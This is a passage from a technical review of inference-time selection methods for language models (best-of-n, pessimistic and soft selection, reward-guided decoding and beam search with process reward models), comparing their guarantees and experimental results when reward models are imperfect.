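A large $\beta$ makes too little use of good scores, which raises $\beta C$, while a small $\beta$ gives bad scores too much influence, which raises $\varepsilon^2/\beta$. Setting $\beta = \sqrt{\varepsilon^2/C}$ makes all three terms equal to $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, which is of the same order as the unavoidable loss. With $C = 10$ and $\varepsilon^2 = 0.00001$, $\beta$ is 0.001 and the terms add up to 0.03, compared with 0.088 for best-of-n with the best choice of n.

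Huang and colleagues call the method "scaling-monotonic", but its guarantee is slightly weaker than monotonicity. If the true reward at some n is above the guaranteed level, it can still fall as n grows, but not below that level.

The more familiar KL penalty does not give the same protection. Its weights are proportional to $e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}$, which can make a highly scored response far more common. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this policy can miss the guarantee for every choice of $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, rejection sampling from it can also need about 22,000 draws, compared with roughly ten times a logarithmic factor for the chi-squared version. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) also describes the linear weights as the more pessimistic choice.

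### Tests on mathematics and chemistry questions

Huang and colleagues compared best-of-n and InferenceTimePessimism on GSM8K, MATH and college-level mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. They generated about 20,000 responses per question and repeatedly drew smaller samples from them. The table gives the relative change in GSM8K accuracy from that of a single random answer, for two base policies and four reward models. The standard errors are about 1 percentage point for Phi-3-Mini and 2 for Mistral-7B.

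| Reward model | Phi-3-Mini, best-of-8,192 | Phi-3-Mini, InferenceTimePessimism | Mistral-7B, best-of-8,192 | Mistral-7B, InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6% | +0.9% | −12.1% | +4.2% |
| Gemma-RM | +4.1% | +5.6% | +22.5% | +25.4% |
| Llama-RM | +12.1% | +12.0% | +58.3% | +57.3% |
| ArmoRM | +13.1% | +12.4% | +63.7% | +53.2% |

High scores from OASST, the smallest reward model, were unreliable. Best-of-8,192 sampling with it did worse than picking an answer at random, and pessimism removed the harm. High scores from ArmoRM, the largest, were sound, so pessimism reduced the improvement on Mistral-7B by more than 10 points.

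Huang and colleagues plotted the scores for one GSM8K question and found that ArmoRM scored at least one correct answer above every wrong answer. Best-of-n with a large enough n would therefore always answer that question correctly. They suggest that ArmoRM is closer to its training distribution on such tasks than the other reward models are to theirs, and acknowledge that their assumptions can be too pessimistic in these cases.

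The comparison also favours InferenceTimePessimism, because the researchers reported its results for the best $\beta$ but fixed n at 8,192 for best-of-n. When they tuned n as well, the two methods performed similarly. They attribute this to the right-or-wrong scoring, for which their theory predicts that tuned best-of-n is near optimal. A test on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges open-ended answers, could have shown a difference, but with 128 questions the results were too noisy to separate the methods. The clearest practical advantage of InferenceTimePessimism is that its performance suffers less when n is large, but the experiments do not establish that it beats best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

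### Judging by win rate instead

Sriraman and Block dispute the earlier paper's conclusion that best-of-n is suboptimal, although Block co-wrote that paper. They object to squared error because doubling every score changes the error but not which answer best-of-n selects. They also question whether a numerical true reward exists when people only compare pairs of answers.

They measure quality by win rate against a random draw from the base policy. Their measure of reward-model accuracy is the pairwise error $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$, the share of random pairs that the proxy reward and the true reward put in a different order. A pair that is tied under only one of the two rewards counts as half an error. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, they prove that

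$$\text{loss in win rate} \lesssim n\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}} + \mathcal{E}_n, \qquad \mathcal{E}_M = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\left(\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi(y)} - M\right)_{+}\right].$$

The subscript plus sets negative values to zero, so $\mathcal{E}_M$ is the part of the comparator's probability that exceeds $M$ times the base policy's. If the comparator picks at random from the best tenth of the base policy's answers, $\mathcal{E}_M$ is 0.6 at $M = 4$ and zero from $M = 10$. With a pairwise error of 0.1%, best-of-10 therefore has a limit of the order of 0.01. Sriraman and Block also prove that no method can beat the best trade-off between these two terms, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Tuned best-of-n is therefore close to optimal, but $n\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$ grows with n, so too large an n can still cause over-optimisation.

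The two papers reach different conclusions because a rare answer can have a large effect on average reward and almost none on win rate. Suppose one answer in a thousand is worth 1,000 points and all others are worth between 0 and 1. A comparator that always returns a 1,000-point answer has an average reward of 1,000 and a win rate of 99.95%. A policy that always returns the best ordinary answer has an average reward of at most 1 but a win rate of 99.9%.

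Win rate is equally insensitive to rare, severe failures. If selection returns a dangerous answer on 1% of prompts, the win rate falls by at most one percentage point, however harmful those answers are. Win rate is therefore better suited to comparing chat responses, where a slightly worse answer does little harm, than to evaluating a safety filter, where a few outputs may cause most of the damage.

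Sriraman and Block acknowledge this limit of their measure. They prove that even a tiny pairwise error allows an arbitrarily large loss in average reward. In their construction, the reward model gives the same top score to a group of answers, some of which are worthless. The proof increases the loss by raising the true reward of the good answers, so it needs unbounded rewards. As a fraction of the comparator's reward, the guaranteed loss is only $M\varepsilon$, where $1/M$ is the share of answers in the group and $\varepsilon$ bounds the pairwise error.

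Counting ties as half an error causes a problem when answers are simply right or wrong. Suppose the base policy is right 10% of the time, and a reward model scores every right answer above every wrong one but never gives two answers the same score. In 82% of random pairs, both answers are right or both are wrong, so their true rewards are tied but their scores are not. Each of these pairs counts as half an error, so the pairwise error is 41%. Yet best-of-n with this reward model always picks a right answer if the sample contains one. For such tasks, the bound is only informative if the reward model also gives tied scores.

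### Choosing at random from the top scores

Sriraman and Block propose a simple variant of best-of-n to stop a large n from doing harm. It draws n responses, keeps the $\lceil n/M \rceil$ with the highest scores, and returns one of these at random. With n = 1,000 and $M = 20$, it picks from the top 50. When n is no larger than $M$, only one response remains and the method is ordinary best-of-n.

As n grows, the output approaches a random draw from the top $1/M$ of the base policy's scores. This makes no response more than $M$ times as likely, so the limit on the loss becomes

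$$\mathcal{E}_M + M\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}} + \frac1n,$$

up to constants. Only $1/n$ depends on the number of samples, and it shrinks.

In the earlier example where only 20% of the answers in the top 1% were correct, best-of-n peaked at 66.6% accuracy with n = 5. The table shows the variant's accuracy in that example.

| M | Share of scores that can win | Accuracy with very large n |
|---|---|---|
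| 2 | Top 50% | 69% |
| 20 | Top 5% | 60% |
| 100 | Top 1% | 20% |

With $M = 2$ and a very large n, the variant is more accurate than best-of-n is at its best n. With $M = 100$, the variant's accuracy settles at 20%, far below the 54.5% of a random answer. Avoiding a decline at large n is therefore not enough, because accuracy can level off at a low value if $M$ is badly chosen.

Sriraman and Block prove that InferenceTimePessimism can have a win-rate loss many times that of their variant, even when each method uses its best setting. This is partly because its weights depend on the numerical size of the scores, whereas win rate depends only on their order. They still expect best-of-n to remain the dominant method wherever a decline at large n is acceptable, because their variant also needs tuning. Their work is theoretical, with no experiments on real reward models.

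Their guarantees weaken when the opponent is another language model. If a response can be up to $L$ times as likely under the opponent as under the base policy, the part of the limit due to reward-model error grows by a factor of $L$. A much stronger opponent may often write answers that the base policy almost never produces, which would make $L$ so large that the limit is useless.

### Why the bounds help little in a new domain

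All of these guarantees use the reward model's average error on the base policy's responses to the prompts in question. A test in the original domain does not provide that number. It could only do so if the two domains overlapped enough. If no combination of prompt and response is more than $K$ times as likely in the new domain as in the test data, the n-fold argument applies twice and gives

$$\text{average squared error on best-of-}n\text{ outputs} \le K\,n\,\varepsilon^2_{\text{old}}.$$

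With $K = 10$ and $n = 64$, the squared error can grow 640-fold. A squared error of 0.0001 in the old domain could then rise to 0.064, which allows an average error of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the new domain includes prompts or responses that never occur in the test data, $K$ is infinite and the old result guarantees nothing.

Labels from the new domain solve this problem in principle, but using them with the n-fold bound is an inefficient way to certify best-of-n. Suppose a developer wants to guarantee that the reward model seriously overrates at most 10% of best-of-64 outputs. To get this guarantee from the bound, the developer must show that the model seriously overrates at most one in 640 ordinary outputs. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 1,900 randomly chosen outputs with no such error. If the developer labels best-of-64 outputs directly, 29 with no such error are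 enough, but the result applies only to n = 64.

Average error can also overstate the risk. If a reward model adds 2 points to every response in an unfamiliar language, its squared error rises by about 4 and the bounds become uninformative, even though the ranking within that language is unchanged. Pairwise error avoids this problem, but like squared error it does not show whether the mistakes are concentrated among the top-scoring responses.

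Coverage, $C$, is also unknown, because estimating it requires knowing which of the base policy's answers are good. If the success rate falls from one in five in the familiar domain to one in a hundred in the new one, $C$ rises from 5 to 100, and $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ grows by a factor of about 4.5 for the same reward-model error.

Pessimistic methods need the same missing information. Suppose a developer sets $\beta$ to 0.0045, the correct value for $C = 5$ and $\varepsilon^2 = 0.0001$, but the squared error in the new domain is 0.01. The term $\varepsilon^2/\beta$ then rises from 0.02 to 2.2, more than the full range of rewards. The correct $\beta$ would be ten times as large, but the developer can't tell this from the unlabelled scores.

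## Guided decoding and the scoring of unfinished text

Unlike best-of-n sampling, guided decoding makes most of its choices before the answer is finished. It therefore needs a score that predicts how good the answer will be if generation continues from the current point. Most reward models are trained only on complete responses, so unfinished answers are out of distribution even when the prompt and base policy match those used in training.

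### What exact guidance requires

Many guided-decoding methods aim, at least roughly, at the distribution that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would produce. It makes each response more common according to its score:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the base policy, $\hat r$ is the proxy reward, and $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. A smaller $\beta$ means stronger guidance. With $\beta = 0.5$, guidance multiplies the probability of a response that scores 1, relative to one that scores 0, by 7.4.

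A program could draw complete responses and accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, but this can take an enormous number of draws. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, point out that even if the target at most doubles the probability of each token, the probability of a whole response can still double with every token. For 20 tokens, that is a factor of about a million. Choosing token by token avoids the need for so many draws, provided that the program knows the value of each unfinished answer, or prefix.

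That value follows from the target. The probability that a response from $\pi_\beta$ begins with the prefix $y_{1:h}$ is the sum over all possible endings, which equals the prefix's probability under the base policy times

$$v(y_{1:h}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta} \mid y_{1:h}\big],$$

divided by $Z(x)$. Dividing the result for $h$ tokens by the result for $h-1$ gives the exact rule for the next token:

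$$\pi_\beta(y_h \mid y_{1:h-1}) = \pi(y_h \mid y_{1:h-1})\,\frac{v(y_{1:h})}{v(y_{1:h-1})}.$$

Exact guidance therefore requires taking the exponential of the final reward divided by $\beta$, then averaging over the possible endings of each prefix. Averaging the rewards first can give a different ranking of prefixes. Suppose the endings of one prefix all score 0.5, while half the endings of another score 0 and half score 1. Both have an expected reward of 0.5, but at $\beta = 0.1$ the second has a value about 74 times as high, because the target gives much more weight to prefixes that sometimes lead to very high scores.

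### A two-step example

Suppose the base policy starts half its answers with opening A and half with opening B. Answers that start with A are right 80% of the time, and those that start with B are right 10% of the time. The reward model gives every complete answer the correct score, 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. But it scores the unfinished opening A at 0.2 and B at 0.9, perhaps because B already reads like a confident reply.

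With $\beta = 0.5$, the true values are $v(A) = 0.8e^2 + 0.2 = 6.11$ and $v(B) = 0.1e^2 + 0.9 = 1.64$, so exact guidance chooses A 79% of the time. A program that uses the raw prefix scores instead of the forecast chooses A only 20% of the time.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One random answer | 45% |
| Exact guidance, β = 0.5 | 86% |
| The same guidance with raw prefix scores | 55% |
| Best-of-2 on complete answers | 70% |
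| Best-of-2 on the opening, then on the ending, with raw prefix scores | 38% |
| Best-of-2 on the opening, then on the ending, with accurate prefix values | 77% |

Guided decoding is attractive because choosing in two stages beats best-of-2 on complete answers if the prefix values are accurate. Using the raw scores instead does worse than picking an answer at random, even though the reward model always scores complete answers correctly. Extra candidates do not help, since accuracy is still 38% with four at each stage, compared with 91% for best-of-4 on complete answers.

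### What reward models know about prefixes

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that Bradley–Terry training on complete responses leaves the scores of unfinished responses undetermined. In their extreme case, a reward model scores every complete response correctly and gives every unfinished one a 0. This model fits the training data perfectly but provides no guidance until the last token.

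The theorem shows only that the training loss permits arbitrary prefix scores. The quality of a real reward model's prefix scores depends on how the model generalises, so it has to be measured. In *From Outcomes to Processes*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) took pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies, and cut both responses in each pair to the same length. Reward models trained on complete responses scored the opening of the preferred response higher only 57% of the time at 5 tokens and 60% at 50 tokens.

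Xie and colleagues' ideal, which they call score consistency, is 100% agreement between the ranking of openings and the ranking of complete responses, but even a perfect forecaster would fall short of it. If one opening can lead to an excellent or a terrible answer and another always leads to a mediocre one, no ranking of the two openings agrees with every pair of complete answers. Some of the shortfall also arises because five tokens reveal so little. When GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 judged the 5-token openings, they agreed with the preference between the complete responses less than 45% of the time.

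The reward models agreed with those two judges on more than 65% of pairs at every length. This suggests that the reward models were scoring the text so far, much as a reader would, whereas guided decoding requires a prediction of how the text will end.

*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) reports that, on 50 HH-RLHF prompts, the correlation between a reward model's score for a partial response and its score for the finished one rose from 0.51 after the first block of tokens to 0.97 after the third. Some increase is inevitable because a longer prefix shares more text with the finished response. The correlation could also be raised by some prompts receiving higher scores than others, which does not help to choose between candidates for the same prompt. The scores were least informative after the first block, when the choice of candidate affects the most text.

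### Guidance one token at a time

ARGS applies an ordinary reward model to every prefix. At each step, Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, take the $k$ tokens that the language model considers most likely and score each candidate $v$ by

$$s(v) = \mathrm{LM}(v \mid x_{<t}) + w\,\hat r([x_{<t}, v]),$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the text so far and $w$ is the weight on the reward. The program appends the token with the highest $s$, or samples among the candidates according to $s$. On HH-RLHF, with $k = 10$ and $w = 1.5$, the average reward was 19.56% higher than for ordinary greedy decoding, and GPT-4 judged the result at least as good in 64.33% of comparisons.

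As $w$ increased, the average reward of the finished responses rose and then fell. Khanov and colleagues measured this with the same reward model that had guided the decoding, so the fall was not over-optimisation in the usual sense. They suggest that token-level guidance can lower the average proxy reward because choosing tokens that score well now may lead to text that scores badly later. This differs from best-of-n sampling, where the average proxy reward can never fall as n grows.

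Rashid and colleagues' remedy, PARGS, trains the reward model on prefixes. If people preferred response 1 to response 2, the method treats each prefix of response 1 as better than the prefix of response 2 with the same length. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the difference between two prefix scores then gives the probability that one prefix's full response beats the other's in the training data. A separate reward model, which scores only complete responses, evaluated the outputs on 100 prompts per task:

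| Method | Reddit summaries | HH dialogue | UltraFeedback instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided sampling | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |

PARGS improved on ARGS, and the improvement is clear for summaries, where the standard errors are about 0.2. Best-of-10 did far better on the other two tasks, but it needs more computation. Drawing ten responses adds nine times the computation of a single response, while PARGS added 4.3 times with a small language model and 0.47 times with a 7-billion-parameter one paired with a reward model about 20 times smaller.

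*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) criticises prefix training because a preference dataset usually contains only one or a few continuations of each prefix. A good prefix gets a low score if its ending in the data happened to be poor, and a poor one can get a high score if its ending happened to be good. Even with unlimited data, the scores would reflect endings written by the policy that produced the dataset, which may differ from those the current base policy would write.

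Xie and colleagues try to filter out misleading labels with SP-PRM, which drops a pair of prefixes if a reference reward model ranks them in the opposite order to the inherited label, and gives more weight to pairs that the reference model ranks with high confidence. With Llama-3.2-3B on HH-RLHF, SP-PRM raised the share of responses that GPT-4 judged at least as good as the unguided ones from 56.3% to 57.0% for ARGS and from 62.3% to 66.3% for CARDS, which selects longer segments. The reference model was also trained on complete responses, so the filter may remove correct labels for openings that look weak but lead to good responses.

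### Value functions and blocks

In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) train a separate model, the prefix scorer, to predict the final reward. The CD-FUDGE version samples complete responses from the base policy and learns to predict each response's final reward from every prefix. The CD-Q version learns to make each prefix's value equal the average value one token later, and the value of a complete response equal its final reward. Both estimate the expected reward. Mudgal and colleagues prove that this is the right quantity for their objective, which balances expected reward against KL divergence separately at each token, but exact sampling from $\pi_\beta$ requires a different value, $v$.

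Guided decoding can use the prefix scorer to reweight single tokens or to choose among blocks of tokens. In the blockwise version, the program samples $K$ continuations of $M$ tokens each, keeps the one with the highest score, and repeats until the response ends. If $M$ covers the whole response, this is ordinary best-of-$K$.

Mudgal and colleagues first used response length as the reward, so the proxy and true reward were identical. Blockwise CD-Q with 6 candidates matched best-of-50 in both length and KL divergence. They then used a learned reward for helpfulness and harmlessness, and a larger language model judged the results. Blockwise guidance improved substantially on the base policy, but token-level guidance added little. Neither matched best-of-$K$ at the same KL divergence, and blockwise guidance also fell short of best-of-$K$ on summaries.

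Noise in the learned forecast may explain the difference. On complete responses from the helpfulness data, the reward model agreed with human preferences 71% of the time, while both prefix scorers trained on its scores agreed 63% of the time. Larger blocks gave a better win rate for a given KL divergence, which also fits this explanation because fewer choices then depend on short prefixes.

Blockwise selection is also stronger than its small $K$ suggests. The limit on its KL divergence adds up over the blocks. For a response of $L$ tokens it is

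$$\mathrm{KL} \le \left(\log K - \frac{K-1}{K}\right)\left\lceil \frac{L}{M} \right\rceil.$$

With $K = 4$ and eight blocks of 32 tokens, this is 5.1 nats, about as much as best-of-440, compared with 0.64 nats for best-of-4. The n-fold bound on reward-model error also weakens, because each choice can make a block up to four times as likely, so eight choices can make a response up to $4^8$, or 65,536, times as likely. A small average error on the base policy's ordinary responses therefore puts almost no limit on the error on the selected ones.

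*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that choosing among 4 candidates for every 16 tokens gave a higher worst-case reward than best-of-16 on 1,024 prompts. By the same arithmetic, with responses of up to 256 tokens, the blockwise method could move 10.2 nats from the base policy and best-of-16 only 1.8. A search that can move further should find higher scores, so the higher reward does not show that the answers improved by the same amount.

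### Beam search over reasoning steps

Guided decoding for mathematics usually uses beam search with a process reward model. At each step, the program extends each of its $K$ partial solutions with $M$ candidate next steps, scores all $K \times M$ results and keeps the best $K$. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (*Know What You Don't Know*, 2025) ran beam search with $K = M = 8$ and best-of-64 with the same process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. They also ran an adaptive beam search, which draws fewer continuations when success looks likely. The table gives accuracy on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark.

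| Base policy | One answer | Best-of-64 | Beam search | Adaptive beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 47.6% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 85.4% | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 82.4% | 70.2% | 85.4% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 86.4% | 82.8% | 87.4% |

Beam search scored higher than best-of-64 with the ordinary models but lower with the two R1 models, which write long chains of reasoning before they answer. With those two, the adaptive version scored 15 and 5 points higher than full beam search while generating less than 40% as much text. These figures suggest that more stepwise search lowered the R1 models' scores, although Park and colleagues present the adaptive method as a way to save computation.

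One possible reason is that reasoning models often correct their own mistakes. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note that the annotators of PRM800K, a widely used set of human labels for solution steps, stopped at the first error in each solution. Such labels contain few examples of recovery, so a process reward model trained on them may give a solution a low score just before it recovers, and beam search then discards it.

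Gan and colleagues' own model, RSP, estimates two probabilities for each step: that it breaks a sound solution ($b_t$) and that it repairs a flawed one ($c_t$). The probability that the solution is sound after step $t$ is

$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-b_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\,c_t.$$

Suppose a solution has a 20% chance of being sound, and the next step has a 10% chance of breaking it if it is sound ($b_t = 0.1$) and a 70% chance of repairing it if it is not ($c_t = 0.7$). After that step, the chance that the solution is sound rises to 74%. When Gan and colleagues fixed the repair probability at zero, accuracy fell by 3.3 points with beam search but only 0.8 points with best-of-n.

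Their experiments also show that a reward model that scores complete solutions well can be unreliable on unfinished ones. With Qwen3-1.7B as the base policy, one random answer was right on 65.8% of MATH problems. A conventional process reward model trained on a fifth of PRM800K raised that to 76.0% with best-of-n, averaged over n from 8 to 128. With the same kind of model, beam search reached 59.8% to 62.3%, below the accuracy of a single answer, although generation settings may have differed between the two experiments. RSP reached 78.3% with best-of-n and 76.0% to 79.8% with beam search.

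Widening the search raised accuracy with only some of the scorers. When Gan and colleagues increased the number of continuations per partial solution from 4 to 12, accuracy with RSP rose from 76.0% to 79.8% on MATH and from 63.5% to 67.9% on Gaokao, a set of Chinese exam problems. With a scorer trained partly on its own confident predictions, accuracy fell from 68.2% to 65.7% on MATH and from 56.4% to 53.4% on Gaokao.

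### Is there a maximum useful beam width?

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, derive a limit on the number of candidates that a search should compare at each step. They suppose that one of $n$ candidates is correct, that it is better than the others by $\Delta$, and that every score contains independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The correct candidate gets one draw of noise, while the best-scoring wrong candidate benefits from the luckiest of $n-1$ draws, worth about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(n-1)}$. This bonus equals the quality gap when

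$$\hat n = 1 + \exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The limit is about 8 candidates if $\Delta/\sigma = 2$ and 91 if $\Delta/\sigma = 3$. In Dalal and colleagues' search, a beam of width $k$ produces $k^2$ candidates, so the largest widths within these limits are 2 and 9. They expect widening the search beyond the limit to lower accuracy.

This seems to contradict Gui and colleagues' result that a larger $n$ is never harmful under independent Gaussian noise. Much of the disagreement comes from the assumption that a pool of any size has exactly one correct candidate. A random draw from such a pool is correct with probability $1/n$, so the share of correct candidates falls as the pool grows. In ordinary sampling, that share stays roughly constant. The table works out both cases for $\Delta/\sigma = 2$.

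| Candidates | One correct: random choice | One correct: top score | One in five correct: random choice | One in five correct: top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 92% | 20% | 33% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 71% | 20% | 70% |
| 100 | 1% | 32% | 20% | 98% |

When one in five candidates is correct, accuracy keeps rising far beyond the supposed limit of 8. When only one candidate is correct, accuracy falls as $n$ grows, but at $n = 100$ the top-scored candidate is still right 32 times as often as a random one. The formula gives the point where the best wrong candidate's expected score equals the correct one's, and selection can still do better than chance beyond that point.

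Dalal and colleagues partly concede this when they call their limit conservative. Beam search keeps several candidates, and more than one may be correct, so a wider search may still help. That is hard to reconcile with their warning that widening beyond the limit "actively degrades performance".

The independence assumption errs in the opposite direction. Dalal and colleagues argue that the errors are independent because the program samples and scores each candidate separately. But candidates that extend the same partial solution share most of their text, so they can share its scoring error too. The formula doesn't account for the risk that, if the reward model overrates one flawed partial solution, all its continuations may get inflated scores and fill the beam at the next step.

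### Perplexity and process rewards in ten subjects

Dalal and colleagues tested beam widths from 1 to 4 on MR-BEN, which has 5,975 questions in ten subjects spanning mathematics, science, medicine and logic. They compared two scorers, perplexity and Math-Shepherd. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under the language model, and lower perplexity counted as better. Math-Shepherd is a process reward model trained on mathematics. The table shows average accuracy at widths 1 and 4.

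| Language model | Perplexity | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% → 71.4% | 71.7% → 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% → 54.3% | 59.2% → 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4% → 38.5% | 42.3% → 51.2% |

Using perplexity lowered performance by up to 5.4 points, while using the process reward model raised it by up to 8.9. The standard errors at width 4 range from 1.3 to 3.7 points, so the individual differences are uncertain, but the process reward model improved performance for all three language models.

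The results show that a better scorer supports a wider search, but they do not confirm the formula. Dalal and colleagues did not measure $\Delta$ or $\sigma$ independently. They inferred the limits from the accuracy curves and found no peak for the process reward model. Independent noise also does not explain the losses with perplexity, since even pure noise would leave accuracy unchanged. If the losses are real, perplexity probably favoured worse steps, such as fluent but mistaken ones, or had larger errors on them.

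Dalal and colleagues also examined 25 questions that Mistral answered correctly at width 1 and incorrectly at width 4. The wrong answers consistently had better perplexity scores than the correct ones, a pattern they call reward inversion. But a search that picks the best-scoring of up to 16 candidates at every step will nearly always end with a better score than a single draw, whether or not its answer is right.

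### Mathematical process reward models in other subjects

The MR-BEN experiment gives some evidence that a process reward model trained on mathematics can help in other subjects, but this evidence is limited because the averages include mathematics and could hide a loss in another subject. Math-Shepherd may also help in medicine or biology mainly by catching errors of calculation and logic, which would be less useful where answers depend on factual knowledge. *VersaPRM* (2025) reports that process reward models trained on mathematics perform poorly in other domains, and instead trains one on synthetic reasoning from several domains.

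Park and colleagues studied a milder shift, from the MATH benchmark to harder competition problems from AIME. They treated a process reward model's score as the probability that the language model would correctly finish a partial solution, and estimated the true probability by generating many completions of each one. Across six language models, the average gap between predicted and actual success ranged from 10 to 28 percentage points on MATH and from 24 to 51 on AIME. Most errors were overestimates. For R1-Qwen-7B, the gap grew from 11 points on MATH to 51 on AIME.

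Poor calibration does not harm beam search if it leaves the ranking unchanged. But Park and colleagues found that simple corrections that rescale all the scores often failed on AIME, which suggests that the overestimates vary between partial solutions. This variation can change the ranking if it occurs among candidates for the same problem.

Calibration matters directly when the score decides how much to search. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the number of attempts needed for a probability $C$ of at least one success is

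$$N = \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

For $C = 0.99$, this requires 2 attempts if $p = 0.9$ and 44 if $p = 0.1$. A program that uses a score of 0.9 when the true probability is 0.1 stops after two attempts, which have only a 19% chance of including a correct answer. When Park and colleagues used uncalibrated scores this way, the program drew about one sample per problem and lost almost all the benefit of best-of-64.

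They then fine-tuned the process reward model on 500 MATH problems to predict the estimated success rates. On AIME, the average gap fell to between 0.4 and 10 points. The largest improvement was for Llama-3.2-1B, from 24 points to 0.4, but that language model solves only 0.4% of AIME problems, so a scorer that always predicted failure would do about as well.

### Whether repeated selection compounds errors

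If a search has a 2% chance at each step of discarding its last sound partial solution, and later steps never correct flawed ones, 62% of searches still have a sound one after 24 steps. The real loss is smaller when later steps correct some flaws, but it can be larger when the candidates share errors.

Rohatgi and colleagues show that slight errors in prefix values can accumulate. In their example, a language model writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* with equal probability, and the target is text without any *c*. A scorer values every prefix correctly except those ending in *a*, which it overrates by a small fraction, say 10%. Token-level guidance then writes *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. In a text of 10,000 letters, that means about 5,238 *a*'s, when exact sampling would almost always give between 4,850 and 5,150. The text still never contains *c*, so the true reward does not fall,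 but the distribution is far from the target.

In a second example, a prefix scorer that lags one token behind does lower the reward. The language model writes zeros and ones at random, and the reward is the share of ones. Exact guidance at the chosen strength would produce 73% ones. The lagging scorer gives both options for the next token the same value, so the output stays at 50%.

Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that errors do not accumulate if the prefix values are exact forecasts of some final reward, even a slightly wrong one. Accumulation therefore comes from prefix scores that are inconsistent with one another. Raw scores from a model trained on complete responses are likely to have this problem. To address it, their algorithm, VGB, occasionally deletes the latest token and tries again. It sets the probabilities of adding and deleting tokens so that complete responses eventually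 appear in the target proportions, despite moderate errors in the prefix values. In experiments on balanced brackets and Python test cases, VGB matched the target distribution better than methods without backtracking.

Backtracking cannot correct errors in the final score. If the reward model overrates a bad complete answer, the target distribution gives that answer too much probability, and VGB samples it too often.

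*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026) describes a method that scores only completed answers, not prefixes. The method generates several partial answers and completes each one a few times. From the highest scores, it predicts the best score that each partial answer would reach with many more completions, and it uses the remaining budget on the most promising one.

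This removes the problem of unfamiliar prefixes but strengthens selection on the proxy reward. Suppose the completions of one partial answer have an average score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and those of another have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The expected highest score among 100 completions is 3.5 for the first and 5.0 for the second, so the method chooses the second. That is the right choice if the wider spread reflects real differences in quality, but if it reflects reward-model error, the method steers the search towards the answers that the reward model scores least reliably.

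## Selection rules that rely less on the top score

If a reward model's highest-scored answers are often bad, one remedy is to rely less on the top scores. Some methods change how the program picks an answer from the scored candidates. Others change the scores, for example by subtracting a penalty when several reward models disagree or when an answer looks unusual. Most of these methods have a setting for how cautious to be, and its best value depends on the reward model's errors, which can't be identified from the scores alone.

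### Softer selection

Soft best-of-n draws and scores n candidates, as ordinary best-of-n does, but it picks the winner by a weighted lottery. A candidate with score $\hat r_i$ wins with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\hat r_i/t}}{\sum_j e^{\hat r_j/t}}.$$

This method is ordinary best-of-n when the temperature $t$ is close to zero, and a very high temperature gives every candidate almost the same chance of being selected. It needs no more compute than best-of-n because it uses the same samples and scores.

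When the lottery uses raw scores, it gives little protection against an answer that the reward model greatly overrates. If 15 candidates score about 1 and one scores 6, the outlier wins 91% of the time at $t = 1$. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) converts the scores to percentiles, which limits an outlier's advantage. With 16 evenly spaced percentiles and the same temperature, the top candidate wins about 10% of the time.

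Percentiles also make a large n less dangerous. At a fixed temperature, the density of the winner's score quantile $u$ approaches

$$\frac{e^{u/t}}{t\,(e^{1/t}-1)}$$

as n grows. With $t = 0.2$, no answer becomes more than about five times as likely as under the base policy, however many samples the program draws.

In the earlier example where only 20% of the answers in the top 1% were correct, best-of-n reached at most 66.6% accuracy. With a very large n, soft best-of-n would settle at 65.7% for $t = 0.14$, which is close to the best temperature, but at 38.4% for $t = 0.01$. With the right temperature, soft selection makes an overly large n harmless here, but it does not beat best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

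Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which makes the number of samples random. The program draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, adds one, and runs ordinary best-of-n with that many samples. Averaging $n u^{n-1}$ over the possible values of n gives the density of the winner's quantile:

$$q_\mu(u) = (\mu u + 1)\,e^{\mu(u-1)}.$$

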